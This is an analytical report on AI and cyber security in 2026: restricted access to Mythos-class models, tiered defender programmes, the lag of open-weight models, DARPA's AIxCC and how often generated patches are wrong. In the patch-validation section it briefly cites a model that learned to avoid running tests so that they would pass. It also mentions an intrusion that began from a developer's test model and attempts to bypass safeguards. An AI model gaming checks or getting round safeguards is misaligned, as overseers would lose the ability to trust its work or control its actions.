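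Attackers' reliance on people probably also limits how far AI can increase the number of attacks. An intrusion earns money or produces intelligence only after someone has picked a worthwhile target, assessed the stolen data and sold it or negotiated a ransom. People still do most of this. If their work takes a tenth of the total effort and AI makes the rest 20 times faster, attackers can complete about seven times as many operations. Even if AI did its share instantly, they could complete only ten times as many. To go further, they would have to recruit more people or automate these jobs too.

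Speed can be of little help to an attacker with a difficult goal. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal actor, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed.

However, an attacker does not need a difficult target to cause harm. Anthropic argues that AI makes marginal victims worth attacking because it lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible reward largely unchanged. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 in labour and works one time in 20. It pays on average only if a success is worth more than $20,000. If AI reduces the cost to $50, that threshold falls to $1,000. Even if the agent succeeds half as often as a person would, the threshold is only $2,000. Criminals could then profit from attacking small charities, schools and shops that were once not worth their time.

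Weakly protected organisations may also hold data that belongs to better protected ones. The ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into a software company took data from about 200 of its customers, whose own defences could not protect it. The possible harm therefore depends more on what data the victim stores, and for whom, than on how difficult the attack is.

Some attackers don't need to sell anything. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and created a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Publishing the data required no buyer or negotiation. The harm to the people in the database doesn't depend on how technically impressive the attack was, and the same is true of attacks that only cause downtime. Both kinds of attack need much less of the human work that limits a ransom business,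 so automation can increase the harm almost in proportion to the number of successful attacks.

Greater efficiency can also make attacks more effective. The NCSC says agents search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts, and warns that they can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years, as Martin reported. A human attacker could find it too, but most would give up first. Speed also leaves defenders less time to respond, as little as three hours in some of the autumn intrusions.

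The efficiency argument is therefore strongest for well-defended organisations, whose attackers still need skill, patience and luck. It is a weak reason to expect little additional harm overall, because most organisations are not well defended and some of them hold large amounts of other people's data. It also applies to attackers who relied mainly on open or generally available models, and would be much weaker if criminals obtained models as strong as those that solved Zero Energy.

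## Claude Mythos and the limits set by restricted access

Attackers in 2026 mostly used open-weight models or models that any customer could buy. Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models, but offered the full cyber abilities of these models only to users they had approved. Attackers without access cannot use them to automate attacks, but this limit lasts only until equally capable models are available elsewhere.

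### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

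Outside evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in developing exploits. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. These results made the risk of a public release hard to dismiss, though they don't prove that it would have caused serious harm.

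Anthropic also lacked filters it trusted to block the model's most dangerous output, and planned to test new ones on an Opus model that posed less risk. The restriction therefore gave software makers time to fix flaws and Anthropic time to build safeguards. The company did not expect the restriction to last, because it thought such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

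### From fifty partners to a public version

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which began with the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, and ten large American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

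On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A single hospital or a small software firm would rank low by this measure, however much it needed help. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

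In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. This contradicts the earlier statement less than it seems to, because Anthropic wanted filters strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and Fable 5's filters were strong but imprecise. They sent some high-risk cyber and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that this could also affect some legitimate security work.

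On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the government to be concerned about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen this method used only to find a few minor, already known flaws. The government's letter gave no details, so the public has only the company's account of the reason.

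The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Since 6 October, security teams and individual researchers have been able to apply for access to Mythos-class models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and Glasswing members are moving to its highest tier. The newest of these models costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

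In April, the public could not use the model at all, but restriction now depends heavily on filters. Anthropic reported that on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-step cyber operations, the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which had been reserved for vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. If the filters on Opus 5.5 failed completely, any paying customer would have a model at least as good at this test as one that Anthropic had withheld from the public weeks earlier.

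### OpenAI's approved users

OpenAI opened its cyber models more widely than Anthropic from the start. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme that gave more powerful tools to users who passed stricter identity checks. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview. The contrast partly reflects differences between the models. AISI found a large jump in ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so OpenAI probably took a smaller risk by releasing a version of GPT-5.4.

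In August, OpenAI divided its defenders' programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describe similar schemes:

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals |
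| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to incidents, checking patches | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation, security testing | Organisations and individuals |

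OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced and sensitive security work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but this made little difference because the model itself is trained to refuse such requests. The test consists of requests that OpenAI wants its models to refuse for most users, so it does not show how often Blue members are refused in everyday defensive work.

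The large difference in completed requests comes mainly from how often each model refuses. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at some specialised tasks, such as turning known flaws into exploits. But it did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and Sol also did best on the standard version of a harder exploit test. A defender denied access to Daybreak Red therefore still has a skilled model in Sol, but it refuses some of the work.

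OpenAI later released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber security. Before the launch, OpenAI said that only a group of testers could use it for advanced security work at first, and that Daybreak Blue members would get this access later. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, to selected Daybreak Red customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests this model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

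By November the two companies had arrived at nearly the same arrangement. Each sells a very capable model to the public with filters, loosens the filters for users it has vetted, and reserves the most permissive version for a small group.

### How the layers of restriction work

A filter that has only a request to test a flaw cannot determine whether the user has permission. User checks provide some of the missing information. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government identity document and organisations for their registration details. Teams that want to carry out attack tests must also provide evidence of their work or qualifications. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, because attackers have a reason to steal approved accounts.

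Checking users also lets a company loosen its filters for groups with few attackers. Suppose the public sends a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a strict filter blocks 99% of the malicious ones and 5% of the rest. It lets only 10 malicious requests through, but it also blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones, which make up 98% of everything it blocks. Now suppose that only 10 in every million requests from approved users are malicious. The company could switch the filter off for them and let through the same number of malicious requests per million as it does from the public.

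SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 5, an earlier public model, to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The Opus 5 filters allowed customers to look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocked penetration testing and the writing of exploits. This roughly limits the permitted work to software owners, who usually have their own source code, although anyone can obtain the code of open-source software.

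Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that gets past the filters. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and can limit or withdraw access if it sees violations of its policies. The company argues that no developer can currently make a model impossible to manipulate. It therefore tries to ensure that any successful bypass either unlocks very little or is very hard to find, and that monitoring detects it quickly. This is a sensible way to design safeguards that will sometimes fail, but it works only if someone notices the misuse before the attacker succeeds, which in some of the autumn intrusions would have meant within hours.

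A company can also let customers receive a model's results without letting them instruct it. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run scans in its product Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from direct access, because it lets a malicious user steer the model.

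Some of these terms require human work that the model might not need. A person must approve every patch that Claude Security suggests. Security firms that use approved access to serve clients must have their own staff review the results before delivering them. Human work in AI-run defence is therefore partly a condition of access, though an observer could easily mistake it for a sign that the model is unreliable.

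### Whether restriction has kept attackers out

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models up to August, although attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The criminal actor GTG-50020 failed every time it tried to reach an unreleased version of Claude.

The first finding is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about nine weeks by the end of August. That is long enough to detect a noisy campaign, since Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. A careful user who made occasional requests could take much longer to find, especially if they were good at passing for a legitimate tester.

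Attackers may also have had little reason to try to misuse Mythos. Most of them attacked poorly protected organisations, for which weaker models were good enough, and a criminal already making money with an open-weight model gains little by risking an account on a closely monitored one. The absence of misuse is therefore partly evidence of low demand. If organisations fix their simpler weaknesses, more attackers are likely to want stronger models and to try to get around the restrictions.

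GTG-50020 tried and failed to reach a model that Anthropic had not released to anyone, so its failure reflects the company's own security more than its checks on customers. Restricted access depends on both. But one criminal actor's failure over about four days is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would withstand a patient intelligence service.

Stolen customer credentials and illicit resale also give attackers access to generally available models.

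Anthropic reported one misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. It concerned illicit distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output so that it acquires some of the original's abilities. Anthropic did not list this among the cyber cases, and nothing published shows that the copied abilities included hacking. Monitoring for attacks may still miss this kind of misuse, because someone can copy a model without using it to attack anyone.

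Checks on customers don't cover a developer's own tests. The Hugging Face intrusion in July began in such a test, where the model needed no customer account. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. It introduced stricter internal isolation and monitoring for Astra.

The evidence suggests that restricting access kept the strongest models away from ordinary criminals for at least several months. There is much less reason to think it works against well-resourced states, which are better able to steal a model, copy one or build their own.

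### How far behind open-weight models are

The restrictions lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same work. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long this takes by comparing the release date of each leading open-weight model with that of the closed model it matched. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were estimated to trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

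The lower figure comes from AISI's 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The upper figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's gap on the simulated networks, which test long attacks, exceeded the 4-to-7-month range. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest cyber models even when it came out. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has few of them, but they are closer to a real intrusion than the short tasks are.

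The open-weight models were much cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised:

| Model | 100-million-token range run | Matched comparison, per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so its actual costs may have differed.

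An attacker could make about 71 range runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the cheaper model fails by chance, but much less if it always gets stuck at the same point. AISI could not tell whether the models it tested stalled because they lacked a particular cyber skill or because they could not sustain a long operation. Someone also has to check the output of all 71 runs, and AISI's prices do not include that work.

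AISI's estimates probably understate the open-weight models' ability slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. The ranges again had no active defenders.

A gap measured in months also does not show how far apart the models' abilities are at any one time. GLM-5.2, released in June, stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that Mythos Preview had already completed in April. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They could take longer than seven months to match it, even if they had been catching up quickly before. AISI planned to test another model, Kimi K3, once its developer published the weights, scheduled for the end of July. Comparing Kimi K3 with the April models would show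 more about the value of restricting access to them than the GLM-5.2 results do.

### Defenders outside the approved group

The leading models refuse many security professionals' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Refusals can matter most during an attack. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during their incident. The intruder was OpenAI's own test model, so the public safeguards hindered only the defenders. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue has closed this gap for defenders.

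Organisations have to apply for access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access reviews. A company that applies after discovering an intruder may not get an answer until the attack is over.

The rules also favour established firms. A small penetration-testing company with no recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. Independent researchers cannot apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. These rules make it harder for a criminal to get access through a fake company, but they also exclude some honest newcomers.

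Approval also has commercial value. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cyber security. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners, and OpenAI allows all three to build its cyber models into their products. A smaller competitor without access may be unable to match them. Customers who could never get direct access may benefit by buying those products.

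Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets access to models that they also sell. Axios points out that selective access lets them earn money from their most capable models while keeping those models from attackers. Their security reasons may still be valid, but this commercial interest is a reason to involve someone else in the decisions. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind. Under Anthropic's present arrangement, the US government helps review applications for the highest tier of access.

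Anthropic's own estimates strongly support wider access. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, less than 0.2% of that number. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that is right, delaying defenders' access leaves them less prepared for attackers who can use such models without anyone's approval.

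Money is a further obstacle for small organisations, and both companies have offered help. Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders on its *Daybreak* page. Credits pay for using the model, but a small organisation also needs staff who can judge the model's findings.

However, exclusion does less harm than the refusal rates suggest. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. Against attacks like those of the autumn, a school with unpatched servers would gain more from a technician with a public model than from a model that writes new exploits. Exclusion most harms professional testers, incident responders and the maintainers of complicated software, whose work often resembles an attack.

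The best argument for releasing a model in stages is that its developer can widen access later but cannot undo an attack. The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake by tightening the filters, which is impossible once a model's weights are public. It is therefore reasonable to take more risk with a closed model than with an open one, and to widen access as soon as monitoring gives some evidence of safety.

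### Europe's dependence on American companies

Defenders outside the United States depend on the American government as well as on the AI companies. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that the June order showed how abruptly one state can change who may use these models. Csernatoni and Pawlak also recall that the US Department of Defense had earlier declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. Washington can therefore press an AI company to cut off foreign users and to loosen the company's rules on how its models are used. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Europe should not rely on a supplier's safeguards in place of European controls.

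The June order was short, at 19 days, and affected only two of Anthropic's models. Most European organisations had never had Mythos 5, so they lost little. A similar order would matter much more if hospitals or power companies came to rely on such a model to detect and stop intruders, because attackers could do harm in less than 19 days. When Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5, it mentioned only "a set of US organizations".

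The normal rules could also put some foreign applicants at a disadvantage. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page states that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which could affect a firm that protects a European defence ministry. These are sensible precautions to keep access from passing to others, but they leave an American company to judge whether another country's laws are safe enough.

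Csernatoni and Pawlak want Europe to reduce its dependence and invest in its own AI defences. Open-weight models offer a quicker but partial remedy. AISI notes that users can run them without sending data to the developer, and that the developer cannot change or withdraw a copy once someone has it. But the two that AISI tested came from Chinese developers and trailed the best American models by months. A European agency could keep one as a weaker backup in case its American supplier became unavailable.

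### What a delay of some months buys

If AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months had applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. The time that defenders had to prepare would then have depended heavily on when they were admitted:

| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model | Time before an equal open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 4 to 7 months |
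| Organisations added in June | From 2 June | About 2 to 5 months |
| Claude Security business customers | 21 August, for scans only | None to about 2½ months |
| Individuals and smaller teams | From 6 October, if approved | None to about 1 month |

This is an illustration, and AISI's caution about the April jump suggests the true delay may have been longer. The later groups also received better models than Mythos Preview, and some could use OpenAI's cyber models in the meantime. Even so, the longest wait for Anthropic's model was about six months, roughly the whole delay that the restriction could be expected to provide.

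Late access to Mythos matters less to organisations that use other people's software. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, everyone who installs the patch benefits, whether or not they have access to Mythos themselves. Starting with the makers of widely used software was therefore sensible. Organisations that write their own programs gain much less, because nobody else is looking for flaws in them, and those that cannot install patches quickly may gain nothing.

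The delay probably does little to hold back Russian and Chinese state hackers, since AI has only refined what they could already do, according to CSIS. It holds back moderately resourced groups the most, because they stand to gain most from AI, but they are also well placed to use a strong open-weight model soon after it appears.

One company can't secure this delay alone. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on some of AISI's tests, and OpenAI offered it to the public. From then on, attackers' access to such abilities depended on OpenAI's filters as well as on Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos Preview. A third developer could have ended the delay by releasing a similar model with weak filters.

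The months are useful only if defenders write and install patches for the flaws the models find. In June, Anthropic wrote that its partners' bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to confirming them, reporting them to the software's makers and getting them repaired.

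## DARPA's contest in automatic repair and the reliability of generated code

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. It was the largest public test of whether AI systems could both find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems in the final repaired most of the flaws set for them. However, studies have found that many generated patches pass the automatic tests but are still wrong. People therefore have to read the patches, which limits how many repairs AI can deliver.

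### The 2025 final

Seven of 42 teams reached the final, each with a system built to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs written in C or Java. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems worked for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial AI models.

The organisers planted most of the flaws, modelling them on old ones but writing them afresh so that the models could not recall the fixes from their training data. They also supplied small test programs that fed input to the software, and a flaw counted only if it could cause a crash through one of these. Many real projects have no such aids. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results:

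| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 43 (68%) |
| Real, unplanned flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. One sentence in the announcement still gives the share of identified flaws that the systems patched as 68%, but the correct figure is 80%. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, of which the systems patched 12. DARPA's count of real flaws differs, possibly because DARPA published it while still reporting flaws to the software's maintainers.

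DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost of one success of any kind, which could be proving that a flaw existed without repairing it. The seven systems spent about $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them repaired. That includes the cost of searching for flaws and of several systems repairing the same one. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent about $103,000 and scored with 31 patches. That is about $3,300 per patch, more than 20 times the $152, though it also covers the system's other work.

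Running unattended also exposed ordinary engineering faults. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through, and the rules kept their makers from stepping in. Another system produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw and then ran out of resources. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The missed flaws therefore reflect both the systems' reliability when run without people and the AI models' ability to repair code.

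The finalists later used their systems on additional real software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by the time a follow-up programme ended in March 2026.

### How the organisers scored a repair

The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) describes how the organisers' software checked each patch. The software applied the patch to the program's source code, compiled the result and ran functional tests, which check that a program still does its normal work. It then ran the patched program on every crashing input that any team or the organisers had produced for that flaw, and the patch had to prevent all of the crashes.

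The last check was stricter than usual because a patch that a system had tailored to its own crashing input could still fail on another team's. Outside a contest, a developer may have only one crashing input, or none, to test a patch against.

A patch earned up to 6 points and a crashing input up to 2, and both lost half their value by the deadline. The organisers multiplied the score for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

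factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. A system lost almost none of its score if 90% of its submissions were accurate, and only about 6% if half were accurate. The organisers chose a lenient formula to encourage experiments. A volunteer who receives one bad patch for every good one would lose far more than 6% of their time.

Accuracy still affected the final ranking. Only 20 of the security company Theori's 63 patches were accurate, and its penalties dropped it out of second place. Trail of Bits took second place instead. It reported accuracy above 90% for its system (Trail of Bits, 2025), but Zhang and colleagues give 79% for its patches alone.

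These figures don't measure how much of the code was correct, because working patches counted as inaccurate if they were redundant, and any patch that passed every check counted as accurate, even one an expert would have rejected. The rules banned some bad repairs, such as dealing with a memory error by removing every instruction that releases memory. The organisers planned further reviews after the round, but DARPA did not say in its announcement that experts had confirmed the 43 repairs.

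### Four ways a patch can fail

Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, checked whether 319 generated patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities compiled, stopped the attack and preserved the program's functions. Only 24.8% did all three. Patches that do not compile are the easiest failures to detect, but most of the failed patches were valid code that applied the wrong repair.

A patch can also compile but break something the program used to do. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, give an example from PHP, a programming language for websites. A function that lists the values between two limits crashed when the limits were of certain different types, such as a number and a piece of text. The official patch made the function treat the limits as numbers and return the list, while a generated patch made it stop with an error message. Both patches prevented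 the crash and passed PHP's roughly 18,700 existing tests. The difference appeared only in a new test that the developers had written alongside the official patch.

A third kind of patch blocks the reported attack but leaves the flaw in place. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent write patches for 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, and another attack the patched programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different attack that worked after a patch had blocked the original one. Human developers make this mistake too. Iranmanesh and colleagues identified 14 gaps in official patches that the projects closed only later, in one case after nine and a half years.

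A patch can also add a new flaw. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a generated patch removed an instruction that released memory, so the program kept memory it no longer needed. Existing tests seldom catch this kind of failure.

Each check covers some of these failures:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Invalid code | Mistakes in valid code |
| Existing functional tests | Broken functions that a test covers | Changes that no test covers |
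| Repeating the original attack | Patches that do not stop it | Other attacks on the same flaw |
| Fuzzing (running the program on many varied inputs) | Further inputs that crash it | Wrong results without a crash, and inputs it did not try |
| Scanning for known kinds of flaw | New flaws that fit a known pattern | Unfamiliar flaws |
| Expert review | Any of these failures, if the expert understands the program | Whatever the expert overlooks |

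*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the current number of vulnerabilities. Automatic checks are fast, but an AI model may learn to pass them without doing the task. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a training run in which a model had to make all the tests pass and learned to avoid running them.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

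Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's 63 planted flaws to two AI agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both agents received an input that triggered a crash for each flaw, so they only had to repair it. Two independent reviewers then examined the patches that had passed every automatic check. They found that 20 of the 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent specialised in security (46%) were wrong. The researchers pooled three runs per flaw for each agent, so someone who took the first patch offered might do worse.

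Many of the wrong patches hid the symptom without fixing the fault. When a faulty loop made a program run forever, for example, an agent might only limit the number of repetitions. Other patches were wrong because the agent did not know enough about the program, such as which of two recorded lengths to trust. An agent may be unable to learn this from the crash.

Yu, Shi and colleagues ran three repair systems on 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects and checked the patches with the new tests that developers had written for their official fixes. More than 40% of the patches that had passed the basic tests failed the developers' new tests. The researchers then compared the remaining patches with the official fixes by hand and found that over 70% did the same thing as the official fix.

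For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the patches fixed ordinary bugs. The maintainers would have accepted only a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. However, they also accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be accepted.

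Maintainers in METR's study also rejected patches for poor style, so its figure is not a rate of faulty code. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, though human developers normally do. Other studies of ordinary bugs found a much lower share of faulty patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect.

Yu, Shi and colleagues' figure may be too high, because a developer's test can reject a valid repair that differs from the official one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that such tests are often written to confirm one specific change. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 patches that stricter tests had already marked correct or wrong. Eight of the 60 marked wrong were correct, and three of the 30 marked correct were wrong.

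Among the 2025 models' security patches that passed basic tests, a reasonable estimate is that about four in ten were wrong. Zhang's reviewers and Yu's tests gave similar results, which supports this estimate, although the two studies used different flaws and definitions. The contest systems may have done better because some of them tested patches against many inputs.

### New security flaws in generated code

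Measuring how often AI adds flaws is harder, because researchers have to find flaws nobody has reported. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a comparison across more than 20,000 programming issues in which the model Llama 3.3, working alone, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so the ratio is a poor guide to how often they add flaws.

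Even the count of flaws is uncertain. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) counted a flaw only if most of its scanning tools flagged it and a person then confirmed it. The researchers describe their totals as conservative. In a small sample of the warnings they had discarded, they found six relevant ones, four in developers' patches and two in AI-written patches.

*PatchBench* (2026) tests whether more recent models' repairs leave the program open to attack, but not whether they add unrelated flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but passed the full security checks in only 81.7%. So in at least 15% of tasks, its patch stopped the crash but did not pass all the security checks.

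### How review time limits output

Zhang and colleagues' reviewers took two person-weeks to check 110 results. At 40 hours a week, that is about 44 minutes per result, nearly the same as the average time the contest systems took to submit a patch. But a team can pay for more computing to run more copies of an AI system, while experts who know a particular program are scarce.

Suppose that an AI system produces 100 patches a week that pass the tests, and that 40% of them are wrong. One expert has 30 hours a week for review, needs 45 minutes per patch and makes no mistakes. The expert can review 40 patches and will approve 24 of them, while the other 60 patches wait. In general:

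correct patches per week = (review hours ÷ hours per patch) × (1 − share wrong)

The number of patches that the AI writes does not appear in this formula. Once there are more patches than the expert can read, a faster AI system only makes the queue longer. The table shows what happens if the patches or the review process improve:

| Share of patches that are wrong | Approved per week, 45-minute reviews | Approved per week, 22.5-minute reviews |
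|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24 | 48 |
| 20% | 32 | 64 |
| 8% | 37 | 74 |
| 0% | 40 | 80 |

Halving the share of wrong patches increases output by a third, while halving the review time doubles it. A system that made no mistakes would still deliver only 40 patches a week if the expert had to spend 45 minutes reading each one. Better models would therefore help most if they made patches quicker to check, or if people could trust them enough to stop reading every patch.

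The expert could also skip the review and install all 100 patches. That would give 60 correct repairs instead of 24, along with 40 wrong ones that nobody had identified. This may be worth the risk for a flaw that criminals are already using, if the owner can quickly undo a patch that breaks something. It is a worse choice for software that controls a hospital's equipment. If a patch only appears to work, the owner will probably mark the flaw as repaired and stop looking at it.

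*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine of them gave no significant speedup or made the program slower. These were not security repairs, but they show that a maintainer's approval is weak evidence that a patch works as described.

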